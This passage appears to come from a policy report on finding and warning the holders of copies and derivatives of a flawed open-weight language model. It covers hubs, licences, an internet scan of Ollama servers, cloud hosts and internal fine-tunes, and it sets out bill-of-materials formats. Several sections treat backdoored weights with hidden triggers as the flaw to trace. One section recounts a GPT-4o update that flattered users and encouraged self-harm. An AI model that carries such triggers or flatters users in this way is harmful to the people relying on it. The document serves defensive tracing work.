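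Meta's list of access requests can even mislead, because someone marked "rejected" may be running Llama anyway. In the forum thread *Cannot download models*, a user complained that Meta had rejected a request for Llama 3.1, and a reply mentioned that there are ways to download gated models without permission. This is only a forum remark, but it is consistent with the existence of mirrors. A developer sending a warning should therefore include the people it turned down.

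### Licences that require a name or a notice

A licence can require people to label what they make from a model, though it can't make a copy report its location. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, anyone who uses Llama to create or improve another model, and then distributes that model or makes it available, must begin its name with "Llama". Anyone who distributes copies of Llama must include a text file called "Notice" containing a fixed sentence that names the licence and its version. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* has the same two rules.

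An investigator can search for both the model name and the Notice file. The name may reveal a derivative whose publisher left the base_model field blank. The Notice file can be copied with the model into a software package that has no hub page, and searching the package for "Llama 3.2 Community License" takes seconds. The file also identifies the base model more precisely, because a name that begins with "Llama" may not include the version.

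The naming rule also produces false matches, because it covers models trained only on Llama's answers, which aren't derivatives. More importantly, it doesn't apply to a private fine-tune that its maker never distributes or makes available. These two clauses also don't require makers to tell Meta anything, so a model's name helps only after somebody has come across the model.

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its licence, which Willison quotes, requires commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative of it to display "Kimi K2" prominently in their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Users of those products can then tell that a flaw in Kimi K2 may affect them. But very few products are that large, and a medical start-up with 10,000 patients could use the same model without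 displaying the name.

The licence for Kimi K3 goes further and requires some companies to sign commercial agreements with Moonshot. US companies have been signing them, according to *Kimi's Tightrope*, an Interconnected blog post on the policy consequences. A signed agreement is a much better record than a label because it gives Moonshot the name of a company to contact. If that company runs the model for others, its customers appear only in its own records. Still, for a model that few organisations can run, signed agreements could cover much of its use.

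### Scanning the internet for running copies

All of these records begin with the download or publication of a model. Another approach is to look for models that are already running. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS reports on such a search, which its security researchers carried out with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

The researchers looked for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on. If its owner changes one setting to open it to the internet, strangers can use software to find it and list the models it offers. Over 293 days, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts (machines reachable at an internet address) in 130 countries.

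Although the machines were widely scattered, they ran much the same models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and then Google's Gemma 2. The order was the same whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days each host appeared. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. Nearly half of all hosts (48%) had a model in the same 4-bit compressed format, Q4_K_M. A flaw that appears only after this compression could therefore affect many machines, and tests on the original weights might miss it.

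The total doesn't measure how many hosts were running at any one time. Of the hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day, so the average number of different hosts seen per day can't be higher than that. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025.

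Even the one-day figure was too high. Many of the hosts, mostly on Amazon's network, offered dozens of unrelated services, which suggested they were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services and was left with about 10,600. SentinelLABS doesn't describe a similar filter in its account of the longer scan, so the 175,108 may include decoys. It may also include some home computers more than once, if their internet addresses changed during the scan.

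The scan undercounts in other ways. It misses servers behind a firewall, where a careful company would put them, and copies of Ollama that still have the default setting. It also covers only Ollama, one of many programs that can run a model. A scan has to check more than Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which it accepts requests), because Censys found over a quarter of the exposed hosts on other ports. Since the scan finds only exposed servers, its ranking of model families may not hold for the rest.

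A scan also cannot establish what a model really is. The host supplies a name, which the owner may have chosen, so a private fine-tune of Llama could appear as "support-bot". Asking the model is no more reliable. Censys sent the 10,600 hosts two questions, one about the model's purpose and one about its instructions, and about 1,500 answered at least one. According to one reply, the model's instructions described it as ChatGPT, with the GPT-4 architecture. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so the host was presumably running something else, perhaps gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

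Finding the owner is also difficult. A scan produces an internet address, from which an investigator can usually identify the network but not the person. If the network belongs to a cloud company, the company can pass on a warning or shut the server down. SentinelLABS points out that if it belongs to a home internet provider, there may be nobody with the authority to act. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% or 19% of what they found, depending on the method.

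The 23,000 persistent hosts are the best place to start for an investigator with a flaw to report. The investigator could ask a scanning company for the hosts that list the flawed model or a recognisable variant of its name, sort them by how often they appear, and send each cloud company the addresses on its network. This would reach some holders of the model who appear on no hub or access list. It would reach only people whose machines strangers can use, and that exposure gives them a second reason to want a warning.

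### What a developer can still withdraw

A developer can always change the copies of a model that it runs itself, but not the copies that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

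The developer of an open-weight model can also take down its own download page. Microsoft did this with WizardLM-2, a language model it released and then withdrew in April 2024. This stops further downloads from that page but doesn't affect existing copies.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in late 2025 was narrower. It affected people who used Gemma on AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Anyone who ran Gemma from their own disk could continue, including the owners of the Ollama hosts that made Gemma 2 the third most common family in the scan.

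Withdrawals of this kind slow the spread of a flawed model, since most people look for a model on its official page first. But deleting the page makes derivatives harder to trace, because the page is where declared derivatives link back to their parent and where anyone worried about their copy would look for news. It is better to remove the weights and leave the page up, with a warning at the top and a link to the repaired version.

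### Proposals to make copies traceable

Casper and colleagues review several techniques that could make open-weight models easier to track after release. One is the watermark, a hidden mark that the developer builds into the weights. Some watermarks make the model behave in a distinctive way, and others add a faint pattern to the values of the weights. A watermark can identify a model or even a single copy, so a developer could in principle mark each download differently and trace a copy found later to the person who downloaded it.

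Ordinary changes to a model can erase the mark. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning (removing some of the weights) made watermarks in models' output undetectable. Some marks in the weights are harder to remove, but they may not survive distillation or a combination of changes. People rarely run a model exactly as its developer released it. In the Ollama scan, for example, 72% of the formats that the researchers observed were 4-bit compressed. Even a mark that survives every change can only identify a copy that someone has already found.

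Another technique, which works without a mark, compares the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of models. Charting all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods mostly assume that each model has a single parent, which isn't true of merged models. They also need the weights, so they could fill in blank base_model fields on a hub but couldn't find a model on a company's private server.

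Developers don't seem to rely on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and for several image and video generators, and found no mention of techniques for tracing models. A developer may use one without reporting it, but an outside investigator can't use an undisclosed watermark.

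Two other ideas would restore a central record by giving up some openness. In split deployment, the developer releases most of the model but keeps some layers on its own server, so nobody can run the model without contacting the developer. This would give the developer a log much like that of a closed service. But constantly exchanging data slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful for safety only in niche applications at best, because it needs specialised hardware. They don't count either method as a true open-weight release, but suggest both as intermediate steps.

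A simpler form of staged release is already practical, in which the developer gives the model to a limited group of testers and publishes the weights only after they have had time to look for problems. Until then, the developer knows who received the weights, as it does when it installs a closed model on customers' servers, and it can fix a flaw before the public release.

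## Cloud marketplaces and inference providers: what hosts know and can pass on

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't have to tell anyone, but a company that runs it for paying customers (a host) has to advertise the model, open accounts and send bills. Hosts are therefore the easiest holders of open-weight models to find, and they can usually contact the customers who use the model too.

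Like any other user, a host can download the weights from a hub. Many open licences allow it to sell access to the model without telling the developer. Others, like the one for Kimi K3, require some companies to sign an agreement first.

Sometimes two companies share the hosting of a model. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is available on Microsoft Foundry. According to Microsoft's *generative ai*, the inference provider Fireworks AI supplies the infrastructure, and Foundry handles deployment and governance. Customers can also bring their own weights to Fireworks through Foundry. Presumably Microsoft has the customer's account and Fireworks has the machines, so a developer reporting a flaw should write to both.

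Hosts run open-weight models under four arrangements and have different records for each. A catalogue model is one the host chose and loaded itself. A host-trained fine-tune is one a customer ordered from the host's training service. An uploaded model comes from a customer who trained it elsewhere or downloaded it. A sealed package is a model that a third party sells through a cloud's marketplace without letting the buyer see the weights.

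| Arrangement | What the host knows about the base | Whose account it has | What it can see of current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue model | The exact file it loaded | Every customer of the model | Requests and running deployments |
| Host-trained fine-tune | The model that training started from | The customer who ordered the training | Use at the host, but not of downloaded copies |
| Uploaded model | What the customer entered, or only the architecture | The customer who uploaded it | Use at the host |
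| Sealed package | Possibly only the seller's description | The seller and the buyers | Subscriptions and running deployments |

### Models in the host's own catalogue

A host knows which accounts use a catalogue model because it bills them for it. Hosts already write to the people affected when they retire a model. Baseten, an inference provider, emails them about two weeks before it switches the model off. SambaNova also promises an email in *Model deprecations*, with two to three weeks' notice for established models and possibly much less for previews. Microsoft's retirement notices also cover models from partners and the community. These companies could warn the same people about a flaw.

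However, customers can sometimes keep using a model after a host retires it. Many hosts offer both shared endpoints, where one copy of a model serves many customers, and dedicated ones, where a customer has its own copy. FriendliAI's *When is a model deprecated from Model API* explains that the company retires models only from its shared endpoints and that they typically remain available on dedicated ones. Baseten offers to help customers move the retired weights to a dedicated deployment. If the host retired the model because of a flaw, the dedicated copies will have the same flaw. A developer should therefore ask the host to warn customers on both kinds of endpoint and to stop offering the flawed version for dedicated use.

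Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart and Google's Model Garden are catalogues from which customers can deploy open-weight models on rented machines in their own cloud accounts. JumpStart's software raises an error if someone tries to load a model version that AWS has flagged as vulnerable. The error message, in AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.core.jumpstart.exceptions*, recommends a more recent version or a different model. AWS probably had insecure software in mind, but it could flag a model with a hidden trigger in the same way. This would discourage new deployments, but AWS would still need to email customers whose endpoints are already running, since they would presumably not see the error.

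### Fine-tunes trained at the host

When a customer tunes an open-weight model at a host, the host has much the same records as the operator of a closed fine-tuning service. AWS's *ListCustomModels* describes a command that lists the models an account has tuned on Bedrock and can filter them by base model. Each entry includes the base model's name, the creation date and the owner's account number. A bank could use this command to check for fine-tunes of a flawed Llama model in about a minute. The results would include only models that the bank owns or that another account has shared with it, so AWS would have to run any search across all customers.

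The base can itself be a tuned model, so the bank should repeat the search for each fine-tune it finds. For each result, AWS's *GetCustomModel* returns a fuller record that includes the storage address of the training data. The bank can look there for the examples it needs to retrain the model on a repaired base. The record also labels models made by distillation, which are worth checking if imitation could have passed on the flaw.

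Together AI, another inference provider, can train models that aren't in its catalogue, which makes its records easier to misread. According to its post on Hugging Face, a customer who wants this has to specify two models. The field `model` names a catalogue model, which supplies the settings for training and running. The field `from_hf_model` names the model that Together AI trains, and only this one is the parent. If Together AI searched only `model` for a flawed model, it would miss fine-tunes whose parent is recorded in `from_hf_model`, and it would also find unrelated models that only used the flawed model's settings.

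The customer can then run the new model at Together AI, download it or have it uploaded to Hugging Face. If the customer downloads it, Together AI still has the training record and can contact the account holder, but it can't see where the copy runs or switch it off. A model with no deployments at Together AI may still be in daily use on the customer's own servers. A host that allows downloads therefore can't safely leave idle fine-tunes until last, as the operator of a closed service can. It should warn every account that fine-tuned the flawed model.

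### Weights that customers upload

When a customer trains a model elsewhere and brings it to a host, the host stores weights whose history it hasn't seen. Hosts differ in how much they ask about that history.

To import a model into Bedrock, a customer provides little more than the address of the files. The service then detects the model's architecture, meaning its internal layout, such as the type and number of its layers. The record in AWS's *GetImportedModel* includes the model's name, its architecture, the address the files came from and the date, but has no field for the base model. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, published the record of one of its imports. The architecture is "qwen2", and the model's name and file address both contain "Qwen2-7B-Instruct", so a reader can guess the base. If Classmethod had called the model "support-bot" and renamed the folder, the only clue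 to the base would have been the architecture.

The architecture alone is weak evidence, because unrelated models can share one and Bedrock's import service accepts models trained from scratch as well as fine-tunes. It is more useful for ruling models out. Imported text models must be under 200 GB and have one of a short list of architectures, so nobody can have imported Kimi K3 at its full 1.56 terabytes. AWS began accepting customers' versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss in November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import now supports OpenAI GPT OSS models* (2025), but only in its Northern Virginia Region, so a search for them can skip the other three Regions that have the service.

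Together AI requires every upload to name one of its supported base models, according to *Upload a fine-tuned model*. It then checks the file format and whether the configuration and architecture are compatible with the stated base. This would catch a Llama model entered as a Qwen one if their layouts differ, but it would miss a model that has the same layout and descends from a different base. The check can therefore establish little more than compatibility, and the upload form labels the field "Compatible base model".

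Even a correct base-model entry can leave out the flawed model. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a fine-tune of Qwen3.5 9B that contains a hidden trigger. A firm downloads it, trains it further and uploads the result to Together AI, giving Qwen3.5 9B as the base. The entry is correct, but nobody searching that field for the hobbyist's model would find the firm's version. If Together AI fetched the firm's model from a Hugging Face page, the upload record would contain the page's address, and the page might name the hobbyist's model as a parent. An upload from the firm's own computer would leave no such address.

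Fireworks AI doesn't require customers to name the parent of a full model they upload. Its *Custom Models* explains that they can add a Hugging Face address, but need to only if they want Fireworks to train the model further. *firectl model create*, the guide to Fireworks's upload command, describes an option for naming a base model, which marks the upload as an adapter. Together AI likewise requires an adapter's base to be a model it supports. An adapter needs a base to run, but the customer may have trained it on a different version of that base with the same layout.

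The uploaded files may contain better evidence than the forms. Both companies require a configuration file, which sometimes still contains the starting model's name, as the rockchatbot example showed. Adapters have their own configuration file, where training software normally writes the base model's name. Fireworks reads only the fields it needs to run the adapter, but it could search the files for a flawed model's name.

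A host could also test uploaded models for the flaw. When a customer deploys a model that handles images, Fireworks already runs a sample image through it to check that it works. Adding a few inputs that expose a known flaw would be technically similar. Customers might reasonably object to a host testing their private models for anything beyond whether they work, so the host's terms should allow such tests before it needs to run them.

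Suppose a host finds a hypothetical 400 uploads with the flawed model's architecture, 60 of which have its name in a form, file address or configuration file. The host should warn the owners of those 60 first. It can send the owners of the other 340 a more tentative message, saying that their model has the same architecture as a flawed one and explaining how to test it if they built it from that base. Many will be able to rule their model out at once because they know what they trained.

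Models uploaded to Fireworks are private by default, but a customer can publish one, and anyone with a Fireworks account can then deploy it. The public catalogue may therefore contain derivatives that Fireworks didn't choose, and a warning sent only to the uploader wouldn't reach everyone who has deployed them.

### Sealed packages from third parties

On AWS Marketplace, a company can sell the use of a model without handing over the weights. According to AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI*, the seller puts the model in a container, a bundle of software and files that runs as a unit, and AWS runs it in the buyer's account. The buyer can send requests but can't open the container or copy the weights. The container has no network access, and the seller can't see the buyer's data.

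A seller that built its product on an open-weight model may be the only party that knows it did. AWS can identify subscribers, and the buyer can shut down its deployment, but neither has a reason to act until someone tells them what the package contains. Some sellers also offer algorithms that train a model on the buyer's data. The trained model stays in the buyer's account, but the seller may have encrypted it. If the algorithm started from an open-weight base, the buyer may have a derivative that it can't inspect.

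Since 2022, the seller has been able to get customer details by email whenever someone subscribes (AWS, 2022). Its sales reports include the buyer's AWS account number, address and email domain. The domain identifies the company but not the team that uses the model. Sellers must keep buyers' data secure and delete it if the buyer asks, so old sales records may have gaps.

Sellers have less control over copies they have already sold. AWS's *Restrict a version* explains that a seller can block new buyers from a version of its product, but existing subscribers keep access. The seller also has to leave at least one version available, so if the flawed version is the only one, the seller has to add a repaired version before restricting it. Existing subscribers will then have access to both, and the seller needs to tell them to switch.

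The base model's developer first has to find out which products contain its model. Some sellers name the base model in their product descriptions. To find the others, the developer can ask AWS to send all sellers of machine-learning products a short message asking whether they used the flawed model, with a warning to pass on to buyers if they did.

### Why forwarding works better than asking for names

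A host has good reasons to refuse a request for its customer list. AWS's *Privacy Notice* allows it to release account information when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law, enforce its terms, or protect the rights, property or security of AWS, its customers or others. A dangerous flaw might qualify, but AWS decides, and in other cases it promises people notice and a choice before it shares their personal information. A host's lawyers would have to consider each request, and refusing is safer. The developer asking for the list may also be a competitor. Moonshot, for example, sells access to its own models, so its sales staff could use a list of the companies that buy them from Fireworks.

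Having the host forward a warning avoids most of this, because the host doesn't have to disclose its customers' names. It can use the addresses it already sends retirement notices to, and customers get the message from a company they know and pay. But the developer can't check who received the warning, and a host may be slow to tell customers that something it sells is defective.

Hosts could make it easier for developers to contact customers directly by getting customers' consent in advance. For certain models, Bedrock already requires customers to choose a setting that lets AWS share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. A similar setting could let hosts share a security contact for each customer, which is much less sensitive than the customer's prompts.

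None of the policies described here commits a host to forwarding a developer's warning about a flawed model. The closest is AWS Marketplace's policy on security problems in the software it sells. AWS regularly scans products such as container images, tells the seller what it found and sets a deadline for a fix. If the seller can't fix the problem, AWS temporarily blocks new subscribers and tells existing ones, who can keep using the product, how to protect themselves.

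This is a useful precedent because AWS warns customers about a defect in someone else's product without giving anyone the customers' names. But a scan for insecure software wouldn't find a hidden trigger in a model's weights, so someone would have to report it. These policies also don't establish whether any host has ever forwarded a warning about a model.

### What to send a host

The developer of an open-weight model may have no contract with the hosts that run it, so its message may arrive at a general support address from a stranger. It has to be easy to verify and to act on. A developer could proceed as follows:

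1. **List the hosts.** Search their catalogues for the flawed model and its known derivatives, then check which hosts accept uploads with its architecture. Fireworks accepts models of the Kimi K2 family, for instance, while Bedrock's import service doesn't list them. Add every company that has signed an agreement for the model. Ask Microsoft to include Azure Government, which has its own retirement schedule.
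2. **Identify the files.** Give the model's full name on the hub, its version and a hash of each weight file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it lets a host find exact copies even if someone has renamed them. Compression and fine-tuning change the hash, so include the architecture and the names of known compressed copies and fine-tunes too.
3. **Describe the flaw.** Include test inputs, the answers that indicate a problem and a link to the repaired version, if there is one. If the inputs would be dangerous in public, send them only to the host's security team.
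4. **Say where to look.** Ask the host to check its catalogue, training jobs and uploads, on both shared and dedicated endpoints. A host with a marketplace should ask its sellers as well. If the host runs models for another company, or buys capacity from one, ask it to bring that company in.
5. **Write the warning for customers.** Keep it short enough for the host to forward unchanged. Tell customers to check copies they have downloaded, as the host can't do this for them.
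6. **Make it verifiable.** Post the same warning on the model's official page, so that the host can confirm that it came from the developer.
7. **Ask for numbers by a set date.** The host should report how many accounts it warned under each arrangement, how many messages it couldn't deliver, and how many uploads have the right architecture but an unknown base.

Without the numbers, the developer cannot judge a reply such as "we have notified affected customers". In the example of the 400 uploads, a host could truthfully send that reply after warning only the 60 owners with a matching name. If it also reported the 340 uploads of unknown origin, the developer could ask it to write to their owners too.

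### How much use hosts account for

If most people use open-weight models through a few large hosts, a developer could cover most of the use by emailing those hosts. Such concentration is plausible for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few organisations can run themselves. If a host such as Fireworks then replaces the weights behind a shared endpoint, everyone who uses that endpoint gets the repaired version, whether or not they have read the warning.

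Nobody has a reliable figure for how much a model is used outside the hosts. Suppose all of a model's hosts report a combined 90 million requests a day. (This figure is also invented.) If people who run the model themselves make another 10 million, the hosts account for 90% of its use. If they make 90 million, the hosts' share falls to 50%, and at 810 million it is 10%. The hosts' reports would be the same in all three cases. Download counts and the Ollama scan can't supply the missing figure, because neither measures how much people use the models. A large cloud's customer numbers can't either, since the cloud may not know which customers run a model on the servers they rent.

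The share of requests can also be a poor measure of the danger. Hospitals and banks may run a model themselves because they can't send their data to a host. They might account for little of the total use but still suffer the worst consequences of a flaw, such as a tendency to get drug doses wrong. Helping them also takes more work, because each organization's copy needs a separate repair.

A developer should still contact the hosts first, because they are the easiest holders to find and can pass a warning to the most people. It should report the number of accounts warned without converting it to a percentage of all use. If the model can run on a laptop, the developer should assume that many of its users are out of the hosts' reach.

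Including a question in the forwarded warning about whether customers also run the model elsewhere could help narrow the uncertainty. If one in five said yes, the developer would know that self-hosting was common even among people who pay a host, but would learn nothing about organisations that don't use one.

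## Private fine-tunes inside companies and public bodies

Private fine-tunes are the hardest derivatives for outsiders to find, so an organisation that reads a warning about a flawed model has to check its own systems for derivatives. It has the files, the training logs and the staff who did the work, but these are often spread across departments that have little to do with each other.

It is hard to judge how many organisations are in this position. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed using Chinese open-weight models in production, but a company can run a model without tuning it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that companies are tuning open models on their own data, but gives no figures. The article is about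 a product from OPAQUE, a company that sells protection for AI workloads and benefits if such tuning is common.

### Where to look

| Place | Who can list the models there | What a search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub repositories | The administrator of the organisation's hub account | Repositories under employees' personal accounts |
| Internal model registry (a catalogue of the organisation's own models) | The team that runs the registry | Models that nobody registered |
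| Storage buckets (rented cloud storage) | The owner of each cloud account | Renamed files, and accounts that other departments opened |
| Container images | The team that manages the images | Weights inside an image that nobody unpacks |
| Contractors' systems | The contractor | Anything the contractor doesn't report |
| Isolated networks | Staff with access to the network | Everything, if the search runs only from outside |

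Models on isolated networks are especially easy to overlook. ITPro's *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal* describes a security product that runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models in customers' own data centres and in places with restricted connections. The vendor aims it mainly at public bodies and regulated organisations. Each customer chooses which version of the model to run, and a warning emailed to head office might never reach the people who made that choice.

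### Registry entries and training logs

Suppose a national tax agency reads a notice about Heron 8B, an open-weight language model. (The agency, the model and the search results are invented.) Every version before 1.2 has a hidden trigger, and version 1.2 came out only last week. The notice gives the model's names, the hashes of its files and an input that sets off the trigger.

The agency should put the names and hashes on a list of search terms. Each time it finds a derivative, it should add that model's name, folder and hashes to the list and search again, until a full round produces nothing new.

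The registry comes first because it is quick to search and usually names an owner. A search for "Heron" finds one model, letter-writer, which drafts replies to taxpayers. A second search, for "letter-writer", finds appeals-sorter, whose entry lists letter-writer as its base and doesn't mention Heron. Both entries exist only because somebody filled in a form. A developer trying out a fine-tune for a week probably wouldn't have filled one in, even if colleagues then used the model for a year.

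Training logs depend less on forms, because the software that manages training jobs normally records the starting weights, the output folder and the account that ran the job. The agency's logs include a record of a third derivative, call-notes, which a team trained but never registered.

The logs also list jobs that started from a folder called `/models/base-b`, without naming the model. The team that manages the folder says it replaced another model there with Heron in January, so the agency has to check whether each job ran before or after the change. It will still miss jobs that ran on laptops or at a contractor, and jobs whose logs it has already deleted.

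### Download and proxy logs

The next step is to find out who brought Heron into the agency. Many organisations send their internet traffic through a proxy, a server that can log each request. If the proxy can read encrypted traffic, its log may include the model's name. Otherwise the log may show only the website and the amount of data, and the agency has to search by size. Heron's 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so a transfer of roughly that size from a hub is a reason to contact the person who made it.

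The agency finds three such downloads. Two lead to teams it already knows about. An analyst in the fraud unit made the third, and he says he copied the model to a disk and took it to the unit's isolated network. Staff there repeat the whole search and find a fine-tune called fraud-flagger. The agency could trace it only through the analyst, because no log outside that network would have led to it.

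A download log misses weights that arrived on a disk, in a container image or from a supplier. It can also miss a compressed copy, which is smaller and may come from a mirror under another name. The agency's logs may not go back as far as the download, and Hugging Face's own data on members' downloads covers only 90 days.

### Configuration, tokenizer and adapter files

After checking the logs, the agency searches its disks and storage buckets. Software that downloads from Hugging Face usually keeps a local copy in a folder whose name includes the model's name, so a search of folder names may find downloads that the proxy log no longer covers. The agency should then search the text of configuration files, which sometimes still name the starting model. One of these files, in a folder called `pilot-2`, contains "heron-8b". This search can miss a model that the developer loaded from a renamed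 folder, because the file may contain the new folder name instead.

A tokenizer file can help identify a derivative when the model's name is gone. The tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a language model processes, and developers often leave it unchanged when they fine-tune. The agency can hash Heron's tokenizer file and look for the same hash elsewhere. It finds a match in a container image for a program called forms-reader, but only after unpacking the image.

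The match shows only that forms-reader might derive from the flawed model, since models of different sizes from the same developer often share a tokenizer. The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a model is unrelated, because adding a single word to the tokenizer changes the hash. If the people who built forms-reader can't say which model they started from, the agency needs a specialist to examine the weights.

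Adapters need a separate search because their hashes won't match anything in the notice. In the most common format, the configuration file lists the base model in a field called `base_model_name_or_path`. The agency finds nine adapters. Five list Heron and two list other models. The last two list the folder `/models/base-b` and date from March, when that folder contained Heron, so seven of the nine are derivatives. This search would miss an adapter that a developer had merged into its base, because merging produces an ordinary set of weights with no adapter file.

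### Questions for teams and suppliers

The agency leaves questions until last because they take the longest to answer and because staff can respond more usefully to a specific finding ("your team ran this job in March") than to a general email. It is better to ask each team which models it has trained or commissioned, what the training started from, where those weights came from and who else has a copy. Asking "Do you use Heron?" works poorly because many people know a model only by the name of the tool it runs in, and will honestly answer no.

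Suppliers should get the same questions, with a deadline. One of the agency's suppliers replies that the chatbot it built is a fine-tune of Heron. Another doesn't answer, so the agency records that supplier's product as unresolved.

The agency now has 13 confirmed derivatives: letter-writer, appeals-sorter, call-notes, fraud-flagger, the model in `pilot-2`, seven adapters and the chatbot. It also has one suspected derivative, and one supplier has not replied. If it had only searched its registry for "Heron", it would have retrained letter-writer and missed the other 12.

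### What a bill of materials would need to contain

Much of this work is reconstructing facts that somebody knew when the model was trained. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system, could preserve them. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether they run a vulnerable piece of code. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that ordinary software bills of materials are a poor fit for AI partly because repeated tuning and redeployment create complicated chains of origin.

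For the agency's search to take minutes, each model it runs would need an entry with five things:

1. The exact name, version and file hashes of its parent.
2. The same details for every earlier ancestor, back to the original base.
3. How the developer changed the parent, for example by full fine-tuning, an adapter or compression.
4. Every place where a copy is stored or running.
5. A person or team who can test it and switch it off.

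Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can already describe a model's ancestors. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) adopts its version 1.7 as a formal standard. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a speech model built on another model, which it lists under `pedigree.ancestors` with a name and version. Each ancestor can have a pedigree of its own. A shortened entry for appeals-sorter could look like this:

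```
"name": "appeals-sorter",
"pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
    "name": "letter-writer",
    "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
        "name": "heron-8b",
        "version": "1.1"
    } ] }
} ] }
```

A search for "heron-8b" would find this entry even though the agency never trained appeals-sorter directly on Heron. Nesting the ancestors also shows which came first. If the entry listed letter-writer and Heron side by side, a reader might think appeals-sorter was a merge of the two. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the pedigree field can also document variants whose exact relation is unknown, which would suit forms-reader.

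CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* has standard names for the third item on the list, including values for full fine-tuning, several kinds of adapter and compressed formats such as Q4_K_M. An investigator could use these to test the least-changed derivatives first. The tuning property is `tune_method` in the taxonomy's definitions but `tuning_method` in its example, so a search should try both.

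SPDX, which the Linux Foundation runs, describes ancestry as a link between two entries. Its *RelationshipType* list includes `descendantOf` and the reverse, `ancestorOf`. A search has to cover both because an author may write the link in either direction. SPDX recommends `trainedOn` for training datasets, so that type won't reliably lead to a parent model.

People may leave the field for a parent model blank. According to SPDX's *AI*, a model's record must have two links about its licence to conform to the AI profile, but the profile doesn't add a requirement to name a base model. In a minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group, the record for a text sentiment classifier gives the model's energy use in kilowatt-hours but no parent.

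The last two items are harder to fit in, because a description of a model's origins doesn't show where its copies are. The next version of SPDX may help. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists deployment configuration as part of what the new version will cover, and the number of link types rises from 59 to 76. Version 3.1 was still a release candidate, though, and SPDX (2026) warned that some features might change before the final version. Until the formats are stable, an organisation can put the model's registry number in the bill of materials and keep locations and contacts in the registry.

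It also needs to update the entry whenever the model changes. Many companies produce a software bill of materials for each release of a program, but a team can replace the model behind the program without a new release.

### Matching a notice automatically

If both the notice and the inventory are machine-readable, software can compare them. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a move to connect AI bills of materials with CSAF, an existing format for security advisories, and VEX, an existing format that lets a supplier state whether a vulnerability affects its product. The paper's examples of affected components are model frameworks, runtime libraries and acceleration software. A notice about the weights themselves would go beyond these examples.

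The answer can use terms that SPDX already has for linking a vulnerability to a particular model: `affects`, `doesNotAffect`, `underInvestigationFor` and `fixedIn`. The tax agency would use `affects` for letter-writer and `underInvestigationFor` for forms-reader, which keeps the unresolved case from being mistaken for an unaffected one.

Governments are encouraging such inventories but not requiring them. In June 2026 the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* that the US cybersecurity agency and its G7 partners had published voluntary guidance on the minimum elements of an AI software bill of materials. A public body could still require a bill of materials in its contracts, and should ask explicitly that it list the base model and its hashes.

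### How complete the public records are

Erfan and colleagues measured how much of an AI bill of materials can be produced from Hugging Face pages. They ran OWASP's generator on each of the 97,940 public models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record out of 100 by how many fields it contains.

The mean score was 54.31, and all scores fell between 46.60 and 68.70. Even these scores are inflated, because every model got the 20 points out of 100 for basic parts of the record, such as the format's name and a serial number, which the generator supplies itself. In the model-card category, which covers information such as training data and limitations, the mean was 19.51%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) contained anything beyond placeholder text.

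The generator may have caused some of the gaps. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 records. It seems unlikely that no publisher had written about intended use, and the researchers acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

For someone tracing a flaw, the main limitation is that the researchers don't report how often records name the base model. A record could score well without naming its parent. A more relevant figure is the share of hub pages that declare a parent, which was just under 30% in the 2025 count.

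The study also cautions that its findings may not carry over to private repositories or company registries, where documentation could be better or worse. A bank with auditors may document its models better than a hobbyist does, while a team that expects no outside readers may write nothing. The findings still matter indirectly, because an organisation that tunes a public model starts from that model's documentation. If the public page omits the model's parent, the private record will probably omit it too.

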